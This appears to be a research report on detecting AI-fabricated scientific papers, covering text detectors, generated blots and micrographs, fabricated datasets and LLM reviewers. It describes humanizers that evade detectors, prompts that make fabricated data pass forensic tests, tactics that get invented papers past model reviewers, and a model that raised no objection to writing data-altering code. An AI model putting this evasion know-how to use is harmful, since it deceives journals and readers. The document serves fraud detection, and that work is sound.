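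This conclusion depends on the kind of rewriting in the experiment. Turning an abstract into bullet points removes most of the author's wording, so the new text is nearly all the model's. Many authors ask a model only for lighter edits. Nakajima and Mizuno repeated the experiment on 500 abstracts with two simpler requests, "Rewrite this paragraph in an academic language" and "Improve the clarity and coherence of my writing". The table compares the three prompts at this smaller scale.

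| Prompt | Detector trained on same version, median of 23 | GPT-5, same version | GPT-5, past versions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet points, then a new abstract | 97.3% | 99.0% | 10.2% |
| Academic language | 88.1% | 93.7% | 5.8% |
| Clarity and coherence | 75.9% | 95.1% | 7.9% |

With the request for clarity and coherence, detection fell as low as 36.6% for one version, even though the detector had trained on that version's edits. More training data would probably help, since detection for the bullet-point prompt rose from 97.3% here to 99.9% in the full experiment. But some lightly edited abstracts may be too close to the original for any detector, because a person wrote much of the text rather than because models have learned to write like people.

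A user can also ask the model to imitate a person's style. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave three leading models five passages by a real author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram 3.3.2 caught all 297 passages that the models wrote from plain requests but missed 25% of the scientific imitations, including 48% of those by Gemini. It missed only 1% of the fiction imitations. Scientific prose leaves less room for personal style, which may make it easier to copy. Epoch AI tested only finished products, so its results don't show whether a detector trained on imitations would do better.

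No person edited the rewrites in Nakajima and Mizuno's experiment, and a cheat can use software for that editing too. For *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues ran AI-written abstracts through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" that disguises machine text. More than 96% of the disguised abstracts got past both GPTZero and Pangram 3.2. The researchers did not check whether these abstracts still made scientific sense. Pangram reports that version 3.3 caught twice as many humanized texts as version 3.2, so retraining seems to help against humanizers as well.

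The experiment also covered only abstracts. A full paper gives a detector far more text, but often a mixture of human and machine passages.

I think the delay explanation holds for text that a model composed, but only partly for text that it edited. Fabricated papers are more likely to be composed entirely by a model, because there is no genuine draft to edit. A mill could still exploit the delay by switching to each new model as it comes out. It could also buy access to Pangram and test its manuscripts before submitting them. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026) gives a price of five cents per 100 words for the latest version, so checking a 5,000-word paper costs $2.50.

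### Have newer versions closed the gap?

Pangram 4 came out in July 2026 and is six times larger than its predecessor. In the company's own tests, it caught 99.66% of AI text and wrongly flagged one human document in about 24,000. It also found the AI component in 98.83% of texts from 13 humanizers, according to The Decoder.

Independent evidence supports the low false positive rate. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 control web pages from before machine text was common, and the detector flagged two. On a benchmark of machine text in languages other than English, Pangram 4 caught 71%, compared with 36% for an open detector, but this is far below the company's overall figure.

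Neither test used scientific abstracts, and Nakajima and Mizuno did not test Pangram 4. Pangram 4 came out before Muse-Glimmer, so its launch figures can't show whether it catches that model. The obvious next step is to run Pangram 4 on the same 92,000 rewrites. Even a perfect result would hold only until a model with a different vocabulary arrived, so Nakajima and Mizuno recommend retesting detectors after every release, on both old and new models.

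Pangram 4.1 was in use by November 2026. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports that Pangram's documentation says the detector is not meant to judge AI translations or reference lists, and warns of errors when it extracts text from PDFs. Journals receive AI translations, reference lists and PDFs every day.

### Who gets wrongly accused

Newer evidence on commercial detectors is more reassuring than the 2023 study of English essays by non-native writers, which found very high false positive rates. Isley and colleagues examined 7,462 applications to a master's program, with half the admission cycles predating ChatGPT. GPTZero flagged almost none of the pre-ChatGPT essays, and its false positive rate was no higher for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test.

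Open detectors can still be very inaccurate. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) used 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers, each in its original form and as corrected by a professional editor. They ran 13 open detectors on the manuscripts from before ChatGPT. One flagged every manuscript, another flagged 93%, and Binoculars flagged almost none. But Binoculars also caught a median of only 2.5% of the rewrites in Nakajima and Mizuno's experiment, so it is hardly a solution.

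Human editing raised the false positive rate of one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25% to 32% and lowered that of another, MAGE, from 17% to 8%. Hiring an editor might therefore make an author more or less likely to be falsely flagged, depending on which detector the journal uses. Park and colleagues did not test Pangram. They also did not include papers by native speakers, so their study can't show whether native or non-native speakers fare worse.

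The bias may also depend on the language and the length of the text. The 2023 study attributed the bias to predictable wording, but *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were less predictable on average than those by native speakers. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that the detection company Turnitin found a significant gap between native and non-native writers of English only in texts under 300 words, which include most abstracts.

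Short extracts can produce false positives for any writer. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) describes being accused of using AI for an essay written without it. Pangram rated a section of about 300 words as entirely AI-written, with high confidence, but rated the whole essay of about 5,000 words, including that section, as entirely human. When deBoer split the section into smaller pieces, Pangram rated those as human too. An editor who checks only the most suspicious paragraph of a paper risks the same kind of false positive.

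The larger problem for non-native writers is probably that they use AI more. In the 2025 admissions cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. The program had banned AI, so most of the flagged applicants had broken the rules. But many journals allow authors to use AI to improve their English, and there GPTZero would flag people who had followed the rules.

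Karr and colleagues measured how often this might happen. They had a model improve the prose of 642 published abstracts, and Pangram 3.2 flagged 64% of the improved abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025. It flagged none of the 2013 to 2015 abstracts in their original form. Pangram's "fully AI-generated" category includes human text that AI has significantly rewritten, so many of these flags are correct by its own definition. These results seem to conflict with the tests at NeurIPS, where permitted edits never triggered a flag, but Karr and colleagues used an earlier version of Pangram and a lower threshold, and their prompt asked for rewriting, not just corrections.

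The results also differed widely between fields. Among the unmodified abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. Karr and colleagues suggest that the long, academic words common outside the sciences raise the scores. Greater use of AI by theologians seems a likelier explanation, because Pangram flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from before language models.

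Suppose 40% of non-native authors and 10% of native ones use a language model to polish their abstracts. If a detector flags 64% of the polished abstracts and no others, it will flag about 26% of the non-native authors and 6% of the native ones. Every flag would be correct about AI use. An honest author who wrote a first draft in Portuguese could show the editor that draft, the translation and later changes. NeurIPS asked for a similar record for 123 papers, but normally gave authors no chance to provide one for the 178 papers it rejected.

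## Generated blots, micrographs and other figures

In much of biology and materials science, the results are images. An undisclosed AI-generated image of an experiment is much stronger evidence of fabrication than an AI-written paragraph, because an honest author may use a model to polish sentences but has no similar reason to use one to produce results. Journals have become fairly good at catching copied images, but detecting generated ones requires different methods, which so far work much less well.

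### What the pictures show

A Western blot shows how much of a particular protein a sample contains. A researcher loads samples, such as extracts from treated and untreated cells, side by side at the top of a gel and applies an electric field that pulls the proteins down. Small proteins travel further than large ones, so each sample separates into a lane sorted by size. The researcher then transfers the proteins to a membrane, adds an antibody that sticks to the protein being measured, and photographs the membrane. The protein appears as a horizontal band, which is darker when there is more of it. If the band is dark for untreated cells and faint for treated ones, the treatment has probably reduced the protein. Many blots include a second row for a protein such as actin, which cells make in fairly steady amounts, to check that every lane received the same amount of material.

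A micrograph is a picture taken through a microscope. In histology, researchers stain thin slices of tissue and photograph the cells. Materials scientists use electron microscopes to photograph particles too small to see with light.

Readers treat these pictures as evidence because they can check a claim against them. "The photos in a scientific paper are data," the microbiologist and science integrity consultant Elisabeth Bik says in Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers* (2026). Li (2026), in *Anyone can fake a scientific image with AI, tricking even academic journals*, adds that people trusted scientific images partly because they were hard to make. A blot, for example, often takes several days of laboratory work.

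A published blot is easy to fake. Authors usually crop it to a narrow strip with a few dark smudges on a pale background, which leaves very little for a reader or a program to examine.

### How software finds a reused picture

A fabricator without an image generator has to start with a real image. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* describes the typical result, in which the same blot bands or tissue images appear more than once, labelled as different experimental conditions. The fabricator may flip, rotate or stretch the copy to disguise it, or splice together lanes from several blots.

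Two commercial programs, ImageTwin and Proofig, look for such copies within a paper and across millions of published figures. ImageTwin's database holds 75 million, according to *Translational relevance of animal models available on brain arteriovenous malformations*. Such programs typically describe small regions of each picture with sets of numbers that change little when someone rotates, resizes or brightens it, then search for other regions with nearly the same numbers. One match means little, since many bands look alike. But if dozens of neighbouring regions match, and all have moved or turned by the same amount, the two pictures almost certainly come from one photograph. The specks and grain in the background help because they differ from one blot to the next.

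A spliced image often also has a straight line at the join, where the grain or brightness changes abruptly, because two photographs rarely have the same background.

A match of this kind is unusually good evidence because an editor can compare the two pictures side by side. The American Society for Microbiology screens revised manuscripts with ImageTwin, and its staff check every flag and ask the authors to explain. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* (Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025) reports confirmed duplication problems in 248 of 6,416 accepted manuscripts, or 3.9%. Some of these will be honest mix-ups. Comparing images across papers also exposes paper mills that sell the same figure repeatedly. *Serving the scientific community* reports that the publisher FEBS Press retracted several paper mill articles after new software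 found duplications between papers.

None of this works on a picture that a model generated from scratch, because there is no earlier photograph to match. The software would still catch a mill that used one generated blot in two papers, but a mill can generate a new blot for each paper at almost no cost. But generators had not replaced copying when the microbiology society did its count. Its 3.9% is almost the same as the 3.8% that a large survey of published papers found in 2016.

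### Looking for a generator's traces

To catch a generated picture, a detector has to find traces left by the generator. Many generators build a picture at low resolution and then enlarge it in steps, calculating the new pixels from their neighbours by the same rule everywhere. This can leave a faint, regular pattern that a camera would not produce. People can't see the pattern, but a program can find it by comparing neighbouring pixels, or by breaking the picture down into waves of different lengths, where a repeating pattern shows up as a peak. Other detectors are classifiers trained on thousands of real and generated pictures, and they learn whatever features separate the two.

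These methods once worked well on blots. In *Forensic Analysis of Synthetically Generated Western Blot Images*, Mandelli, Cozzolino and colleagues (2021) made 24,000 synthetic blots with four generators and collected 14,000 real ones. Detectors developed for ordinary photographs distinguished the two with high accuracy, without having been trained on synthetic blots. However, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2022) warned in *AI-enabled image fraud in scientific publications* that both human inspection and forensic tools would have great difficulty with generated figures.

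Tests on newer generators largely support that warning. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SciFigDetect*, tested nine detectors on about 73,000 real figures and 151,000 synthetic ones from two recent generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's GPT-image-1.5. The figures were diagrams and experimental results, mostly from AI research, and not blots. Used as supplied, no detector caught more than about 15% of the synthetic figures, and five caught fewer than 3%. The researchers had resized the synthetic figures to match the real ones, which may have erased some of the traces these detectors rely on, but authors and publishers also resize figures.

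A detector called Effort caught far more synthetic figures when it had been trained on figures from the same generator. As supplied, it caught 1% of the synthetic figures. After training on figures from Nano Banana, it caught 98% of that generator's figures but only 28% of GPT's. After training on both, it caught 96% of GPT's and 93% of Nano Banana's, and wrongly flagged under 2% of the real ones. Text detectors had the same weakness with unfamiliar generators in Nakajima and Mizuno's experiment.

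Compression makes generated images harder to detect, a problem that text detectors don't have. Saving a picture as a JPEG discards some of its finest detail, where a generator's traces tend to be, and resizing blends neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues saved their test figures at several levels of compression, and even the mildest reduced Effort's average accuracy from 96% to 72%.

Even 72% is only about five points better than a program would score by calling every figure synthetic. Hu and colleagues averaged accuracy over real figures, GPT's figures and Nano Banana's figures, so such a program would score 66.7%. When they added random noise to the figures, Effort scored between 66.7% and 66.8%, so it was probably flagging nearly every figure, including the real ones.

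Bik points to the same difficulty with published papers. Publishers compress images heavily, which removes the pixel-level detail. An editor who screens the submitted files has a better chance of detecting a generated image than a reader who downloads the article, unless the authors have already compressed or screenshotted their figures.

### Three free detectors and 96 blots

Gosselin (2025), in *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, tested detectors that an editor might find with a quick web search. The test used 48 blots that ChatGPT generated in May 2024 and 48 real ones from articles published in four biology journals in 2015, before such generators existed. Gosselin cropped every blot to four lanes and ran it through the first three free detectors in the search results that needed no subscription. Each detector gave a probability that the image was AI-generated, and anything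 above 50% counted as a flag.

The last column of the table gives the positive predictive value, or how often a flag would be right, if 5% of the blots a journal received were generated.

| Detector | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct flags at a 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is It AI? | 95.8% | 54.2% | 10% |
| Illuminarty | 70.8% | 41.7% | 6% |
| Hive Moderation | 18.8% | 87.5% | 7% |

Is It AI? was by far the most sensitive. Out of 1,000 blots, 50 of them generated, it would catch 48 of the generated ones but also flag about 435 of the 950 real ones, so only about one in ten flagged blots would be generated. Illuminarty's flags would be right barely more often than random picks, which would be right 5% of the time.

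Gosselin then cropped the same blots to their two middle lanes. The sensitivity of Is It AI? fell to 58% and its specificity rose to 92%, which would make about 27% of its flags correct at the same base rate. Its AUROC stayed at 0.90 (0.5 is guessing), so the detector still ranked the blots about as well as before, but cropping had lowered its scores for both real and generated ones.

The 50% threshold was therefore partly responsible for the poor results, and a higher one would have reduced the false alarms on four-lane blots. But the best threshold evidently depends on how tightly the image is cropped, which varies widely between figures.

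A newer test included two of the same detectors. For *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes* (2026), Luo, Tang and colleagues took 52 real images from 16 published studies and had ChatGPT Images 2.0 alter each one to appear to show a different result. The images included blots and photographs of tumours grown under the skin of laboratory animals. A typical instruction was to keep the background and reverse the trend in the protein. Is It AI? had an AUROC of 0.73 on these images, and Illuminarty had 0.49, no better than guessing. A third product, AI or Not, did best at 0.79.

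The images in the two studies were too different for a direct comparison, and the companies may have changed their detectors between the studies. Luo and colleagues also needed five to ten attempts per image on average and discarded the failures, so they tested the detectors only on the most convincing forgeries. Someone faking a paper would presumably do the same selection.

When a model alters a published figure instead of inventing an image from scratch, duplication software might recognise parts of the original, if the model has preserved them closely enough. Luo and colleagues did not test this.

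### Tools made for scientific images

General detectors might do badly on blots because their developers trained them on faces and landscapes. An authentic blot can have faint bands, a smooth background and blurred edges, all of which would look suspicious in an ordinary photograph.

Shao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *GAN-Blot*, tested general and specialised detectors on synthetic blots from a generator they built for the purpose. They have no evident stake in any of the detectors, but they have an interest in showing that their images are hard to detect. The table shows how six general detectors performed on 1,640 randomly chosen synthetic blots and 1,654 real ones from publications.

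| Detector | Synthetic blots flagged | Real published blots flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RINE | 30.8% | 10.7% |
| UnivFD | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| Effort | 18.0% | 28.5% |
| FatFormer | 1.0% | 0% |
| LNCLIP-DF | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| NPR | 0.1% | 0% |

The detector Effort flagged real blots more often than synthetic ones, which is worse than chance. The three lowest-scoring detectors classified almost every image as real. Only RINE had any useful sensitivity, but it caught just 11% of the 360 synthetic blots that the researchers had checked for plausibility.

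Two detectors that other researchers had designed for blots did no better. The first separated real from synthetic images in its developers' own collection, but gave Shao and colleagues' synthetic blots about the same scores as real ones. Half of the second detector's 120 configurations had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) below 49.5%, and only four exceeded 60%. With so many configurations, a few would probably have looked promising by chance.

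Shao and colleagues also paid for Proofig and ImageTwin, which both check for AI-generated images as well as duplicated ones, to scan a small set of examples. Neither flagged any as AI-generated. The set was too small to estimate an error rate, but the result is consistent with other reports. Chemistry World reports that Mike Rossner, an image integrity consultant, ran Proofig on a published article containing electron microscope pictures made with ChatGPT, and it flagged none of them. When Proofig's founder, Dror Kolodkin-Gal, ran the same article, the program flagged one figure. He explained that the company tunes the program to produce very few false positives, to protect authors from unfair accusations, and accepts that it will miss some generated images.

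That choice is sensible while most submitted figures are real, but it means a clean scan is weak evidence that a figure is genuine. Bik, who uses both products, told Times Higher Education in August 2026 that they are very helpful for finding reused images but "have trouble" with generated ones. In Bik's experience, the products miss some generated images, flag others with low confidence, and sometimes flag low-contrast pictures from older papers that are probably genuine.

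The detectors in all these tests had probably never trained on images from the generators used. Nobody has yet shown whether training a detector on Shao and colleagues' blots would enable it to catch them, though the results with Effort on paper figures suggest that it might. The researchers plan to release almost 46,000 synthetic blots, which would let developers test this. Haihong E, a computer scientist at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications whose team supplies a detector to Chinese universities and publishers, told Times Higher Education that the team keeps collecting new cases of AI fraud to update its models. Li expects such systems to almost always lag behind the generators.

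### Can people tell?

Human reviewers are an unreliable fallback. In the largest test, *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data* (2024), Hartung, Reuter and colleagues showed 816 students eight real and eight generated images of mouse kidney tissue. The 290 students who had never worked with such images classified 54.5% correctly, slightly better than guessing. The 526 with experience classified 69.3% correctly.

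The "experts" of the title were undergraduates, mainly in biomedical subjects, so a practising pathologist might do better. But the students knew that some of the images were fake, which a peer reviewer normally has no reason to suspect. The researchers also trained the generator on very few pictures. Images from a version trained on 15 real pictures were harder to identify than those from a version trained on three, and a forger could easily collect hundreds. Ten of the experienced students classified every image correctly, many more students than the group's average would predict, so a few people may have a talent for this.

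The experienced students correctly classified about 69% of both the real and the generated images. If 5% of images were generated, only about one in ten of the images they called fake would actually be generated, the same proportion as for the best of Gosselin's free detectors.

Specialists have done worse on other kinds of image. In *Deep generative classification of blood cell morphology* (2025), Deltadahl, Gilbey and colleagues trained a generative model on 32,619 images of blood cells to improve diagnosis. To check that the model had learned what real cells look like, they asked ten haematologists to tell its images from real ones. Each judged 288 images, and overall they were right 52.3% of the time.

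Nadiia Davydiuk, Quinn Besford, Matthew Faria and colleagues showed 250 scientists six pairs of microscope images of nanomaterials, each with one real image and one from ChatGPT. *Data integrity in materials science in the era of AI* (Reeves-McLaren and Moth-Lund Christensen, 2025) reports that 40% to 51% of answers were correct for most pairs, and that the scientists did no better than chance on four of the six. The fakes took less than an hour to make. Besford, who led one of the groups, couldn't tell the images apart either when Davydiuk first showed them to him.

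The 24 reviewers in Luo and colleagues' study all had doctorates and more than five years of research experience. They called 38.5% of the altered images fake and the same share of the real ones, so their judgments did not distinguish between the two.

Expertise helps people spot clumsy fakes. Shao and colleagues showed synthetic blots from several generators to three specialists, two of them molecular biologists, and to nine image-processing engineers who knew little about blots. The engineers failed to identify 47.5% of the images from one general-purpose generator as synthetic, while the specialists missed fewer than 10%. The specialists missed 81% of the images from the researchers' own generator, but they found faults in 44% of those images when they looked separately for unrealistic bands or backgrounds. Asking reviewers to look for specific biological faults may therefore work better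 than asking them whether an image seems real. However, real blots can look odd too, and the published results don't include how often the specialists found faults in those.

### A tape measure in the *New England Journal of Medicine*

On April 18, 2026, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a short report on an 87-year-old man with lung damage from a forest fire. Its photograph showed black casts of his airways beneath a tape measure. A commenter on PubPeer soon noticed that the tape started at 30 or 40 and that the smaller numbers between these marks did not count up correctly. According to Retraction Watch's *NEJM retracts case study for AI-manipulated imagery* (2026), the journal retracted the report in a notice dated April 29. In it, the authors said they had used an AI tool to move the tape measure to the top of the image and had not known the journal's rules on image manipulation.

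Xiangdong Mu, one of the two authors, told Retraction Watch that the team had placed the ruler crookedly during emergency treatment and had only straightened it, without changing any clinical information. Mu said they had sent the journal the raw images. He also said they could very easily have fixed the jumbled numbers with AI, but had left them alone to keep the data authentic.

If this account is right, the edit was not fabrication. One Retraction Watch reader suggested that a correction with the original photograph would have been fairer. Either way, it is worrying that the journal's checks before publication did not stop the image, and that a reader caught it only because the tool had garbled some numbers. Mu's remark implies that someone who wanted to deceive would have corrected the numbers.

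It also shows why "is this image AI-generated?" can be a bad question. Jinjin Gu, who led the 2022 warning about generated figures, told Times Higher Education that software may sharpen, relight or partly fill in a real photograph. A detector that correctly flagged the ruler would not have shown whether anyone had altered the airway casts. Gu also pointed out that a disclosed AI illustration can be legitimate, and that conventional editing can make a figure seriously misleading. Haihong E said that researchers regard many manipulations as minor modifications, which makes them common and hard to police.

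### Original files

The raw photograph would settle the question that a detector can't. Rossner, Besford, Hartung and colleagues, and Luo and colleagues all want journals or institutions to collect instruments' output files along with the finished figures.

For a blot, the original would normally show the whole membrane, including the lanes and bands the author cropped out. A reviewer could check whether the band lies at the right height for the protein's weight. The file also has metadata, such as the time of the exposure and the instrument's settings. Hartung and colleagues argue that an image and its metadata together are much harder to fake than an image alone, and that original files give forensic software the fine detail that compression removes. They add that requiring original files seems to deter fraud. Asking before publication is best, since authors may be unable to find the files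 years later.

Luo and colleagues propose that editors routinely check image metadata and flag any image without it. Missing metadata is a reasonable ground for requesting the original, but it is poor evidence of fraud, because taking a screenshot or converting a file can remove metadata from a genuine image too.

Original files can be forged too. Metadata is mostly text that anyone can change with the right software, and a model that can draw a cropped blot can presumably draw a whole membrane. Forgery is already easy for measurements that instruments store as lists of numbers. Reeves-McLaren and Moth-Lund Christensen asked a generative AI tool for code to alter X-ray diffraction data, which materials scientists use to identify the crystals in a sample. In well under an hour they had a reusable program that deleted the peaks of an unwanted impurity and filled the gap with believable random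 background, and another that cleaned up the results of long battery tests. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer*, a 2026 article, puts the time needed at minutes and reports that the model raised no ethical objection, but it still argues for collecting raw data.

Researchers have tested many times how well people and software detect forgeries in finished pictures, but nobody seems to have run a comparable test with complete sets of instrument files. The claim that these are much harder to fake is therefore plausible but unproven.

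The best argument for asking for raw files is that they have to agree with one another. A paper with 20 blots needs 20 membranes, with exposure times in a believable order and settings that suit the instrument. Some measurements also have to obey physical laws. For example, the Kramers–Kronig relations link how strongly a material absorbs light at different wavelengths to how it bends light, so a reviewer with the raw numbers can calculate one from the other and check that they match. Reeves-McLaren and Moth-Lund Christensen think that AI tools could easily produce spectra that look right but break this rule. A careful forger could tell the model to follow the rule, but would need to know it exists, and many honest researchers reportedly overlook it.

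When the author deposits the files also matters, because a forger who is asked for raw data can fabricate a file to match the figure. Rossner favours institutional repositories that protect raw data from alteration or deletion. If a laboratory's instruments sent their files there on the day of each experiment, a forger would have to plan the fabrication before writing the paper, and a paper mill without a laboratory would have nothing to deposit.

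### Signed image records

A digital signature can reveal later changes to a file. Hartung and colleagues suggest C2PA, a technical standard for recording a file's origin and history. A camera or microscope that supports such a standard calculates a hash for each image it saves, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one pixel. It then signs the hash with a secret key stored in the device. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signature is valid and that the image still produces the same hash. Editing software can add its own signed entries to record each change.

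With such a record, the editors could have seen that someone had edited the airway photograph after it was taken, and compared it with the signed original. Gu favours this general approach, which he calls "positive authentication", over trying to recognise fakes from a final JPEG. It doesn't depend on the quality of the generator, because even a perfect fake lacks a valid signature from a microscope.

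However, someone who extracted a device's secret key could sign any image, and a signing camera pointed at a generated picture on a screen would produce a validly signed photograph of a fake. The second trick would be harder with an electron microscope, which needs a physical specimen. Signing also depends on manufacturers building it into their instruments. Laboratories keep expensive equipment for many years, so for a long time an image will usually be unsigned because the microscope is old rather than because the author is dishonest.

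A signature also cannot establish what was in the sample. A researcher who runs a real blot of one protein and labels it as another still has a genuine photograph, an intact original file and a valid signature. Repeating the experiment could expose the false label, and Faria suggests publishing replication studies alongside high-impact papers, but funding for them is hard to get.

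## Invented datasets, tables and references

A reader can check numbers and references without knowing who or what produced them. An average has to be arithmetically possible for the number of people measured, and a cited paper has to exist. Anyone with a calculator or a library catalogue can confirm a mistake in either, but it is rarely this easy to confirm that an image of a blot was generated. Early chatbots often made such mistakes, but newer models seem to make far fewer.

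### A trial that never took place

In 2023, the eye surgeons Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare reported in *JAMA Ophthalmology* that they had asked GPT-4 to invent data for a clinical trial. They used a version of the model that could write and run code. The imaginary trial compared two kinds of corneal transplant for keratoconus, a disease that thins the cornea and distorts vision. The surgeons told the model which operation should do better, and it produced records for hundreds of patients in which that operation had a clear advantage. A real trial had found similar results for both operations.

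*Nature*'s news team then asked Jack Wilkinson, a biostatistician at the University of Manchester, and his colleague Zewen Lu to examine the data. They found that many patients' names did not match their recorded sex. Eyesight before the operation did not correlate with eyesight afterwards, although patients who start with worse vision usually end with worse vision too. The model had probably generated each column independently.

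Too many of the patients' ages also ended in 7 or 8. In a real trial of 300 patients, about 60 ages (20%) should end in one of these digits. Chance alone would produce 90 or more in fewer than one in 10,000 such trials. People who invent numbers tend to overuse certain digits, and this model's output apparently shows the same pattern.

All of these faults are easy to fix once someone has pointed them out. Taloni and a larger group showed this in 2025, in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*. They had GPT-4o invent 12 datasets, and 103 of their 304 forensic tests (34%) found signs of fabrication, such as patients whose first appointment was at a weekend. The group then built a customised version of the model with instructions to avoid these faults. Only 14 of the 304 tests on its 12 datasets (5%) found signs of fabrication, and some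 of the datasets passed as genuine.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer models are better at following long instructions and writing simulations. A cheat still needs to know which tests to prepare for, but can learn what to avoid from the published tests, much as they can from the public list of tortured phrases.

### Averages that cannot occur

Journals often receive a paper's summary figures without the data behind them. In 2017, Nick Brown and James Heathers published a test for this situation called GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means), which works on averages of whole numbers.

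Suppose 30 people rate their pain from 0 to 10 in whole numbers, and a paper reports an average of 4.26. The ratings must add up to a whole number, but 30 × 4.26 is 127.8. A total of 127 gives an average of 4.23 and a total of 128 gives 4.27, so no set of 30 ratings can average 4.26.

With 30 people, only 30 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals can occur. A made-up average would therefore fail the GRIM test about 70% of the time, and five made-up averages would all pass only about 0.2% of the time. The test becomes less effective as the sample grows. With 100 people or more, every two-decimal average is possible, so GRIM could not have caught the eye-surgery trial.

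The program statcheck does something similar for significance tests. If a paper reports a *t* statistic of 2.20 with 28 degrees of freedom, the two-sided *p*-value has to be about 0.036, so a paper that gives it as 0.01 contains a mistake.

An impossible average may well be an honest mistake. When Brown and Heathers applied GRIM to 71 psychology papers, 36 had at least one impossible average. Authors mistype numbers, or forget to mention that two of their 30 participants skipped a question. A failed GRIM test is close to proof of an error but only weak evidence of fabrication, unless a paper fails it many times.

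A language model that writes code can also produce fabricated results that pass GRIM and statcheck, even if nobody designed them to. If the code simulates 30 patients and calculates the average from their ratings, the average is one that 30 ratings can produce. The two tests mainly catch results that someone typed straight into a table. Neither test helps against worthless papers that use real public data, because the arithmetic in those papers is usually correct.

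### Tables that are too tidy

In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) looked for subtler signs of fabrication in tables of results. They reasoned that a language model trained on thousands of tables can easily imitate their headings and labels, but would have more difficulty imitating numbers from real experiments.

To test this, the researchers collected 1,012 recent human-written papers on natural language processing and had GPT-4o write 976 fabricated papers in the same field. The model received abstracts from a group of related papers and a template with the usual sections, then invented a study and its results. Together, the two collections contained 5,284 tables. For a separate test, the researchers added 197 fabricated papers by a newer model, GPT-5.2, and 203 more human-written ones.

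Three doctoral students in computer science tried to tell 25 fabricated tables from 25 real ones. They did only moderately better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.66.

The program's main measure is perplexity, which describes how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives the *i*-th of *n* tokens a probability of *p*ᵢ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ).

A text in which every token had a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Huang and colleagues made two versions of each table, one with the numbers masked and one with the words removed. They calculated the perplexity of each version with a small model such as GPT-2, then subtracted the perplexity of the words from that of the digits. A large difference means that the digits are surprising for a table with such conventional wording. Comparing two parts of the same table should reduce the effect of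 an unusual topic.

They also measured how regular the numbers were. In GPT-4o's tables, 42% of columns rose or fell without a break, compared with 19% in human tables. The most common number made up an average of 20% of the values in GPT-4o's tables and 11% in human tables. Human tables more often had rows in which one number was the difference between two others, as when a column shows the improvement over an older method.

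The table shows how well different feature sets worked, with GPT-2 as the scoring model and a threshold meant to flag 5% of human-written papers.

| Features | Fabricated papers by | AUROC | Fabricated papers caught | Human papers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch between words and digits | GPT-4o | 0.64 | 14% | 4% |
| Mismatch and three perplexity scores | GPT-4o | 0.88 | 37% | 7% |
| Shape of the table | GPT-4o | 0.96 | 85% | 5% |
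| All features | GPT-4o | 0.99 | 93% | 5% |
| All features | GPT-5.2 | 0.88 | 22% | 5% |

Huang and colleagues present the mismatch as their key signal, but by itself it was the weakest. Its AUROC rose with larger scoring models, to at most 0.79. Table shape, such as the number of rows and columns, separated the two collections almost as well as all the signals combined. This is less encouraging than the headline score, because shape has little to do with whether anyone ran an experiment. It probably reflects how GPT-4o filled in the template, and a cheat could change it by asking for bigger tables.

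The program caught only 22% of the papers fabricated with GPT-5.2. If 200 of 10,000 submissions were fabricated with that model, the program would catch about 43 of them and wrongly flag about 530 honest papers. The researchers used the GPT-5.2 papers only for testing, so retraining on them might recover much of the loss, as it did for detectors of AI-written abstracts. No scoring model was best against every generator, so it is hard to choose one in advance.

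Huang and colleagues also ran the program on 1,469 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, the main conference in the field. It flagged 17, or 1.2%. At its intended false positive rate of 5%, it would have flagged about 73 even if every paper were genuine. The 17 flags are therefore no evidence that the conference published fabrications, and the researchers treat them only as a reason to look more closely. The low number suggests that a threshold set on one collection can flag a very different share of papers in another.

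The program takes the median over a paper's tables, so it can also miss a single invented table among several real ones. That is a likely form of cheating for someone who did most of the work but disliked one result.

### Asking other models to review

A reviewer can consider a paper's whole argument as well as its tables, and some conferences have begun to use language models as reviewers. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such reviewers would notice papers with no research behind them. GPT-5 wrote papers on AI topics, inventing all the results and graphs. Three other OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then scored the papers.

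To relate scores to acceptance decisions, the researchers first had the three models score 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading AI conference that accepted about 32% of its submissions. A threshold of 7 for the average score came closest to reproducing that acceptance rate. They also used a more lenient threshold of 6.67, above which a real paper had at least an even chance of acceptance by the human reviewers.

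GPT-5 wrote the papers using five tactics, separately and all together. The last column of the table gives the share of papers for which at least one model raised an integrity concern.

| Tactic | Accepted at 7 | Accepted at 6.67 | Integrity concern raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim very large improvements | 67% | 82% | 40% |
| Compare only with weak or convenient rivals | 32% | 49% | 35% |
| Add elaborate statistics | 54% | 70% | 32% |
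| Polish the presentation | 44% | 59% | 31% |
| Include a proof with a hidden gap | 35% | 54% | 34% |
| All five | 52% | 69% | 52% |

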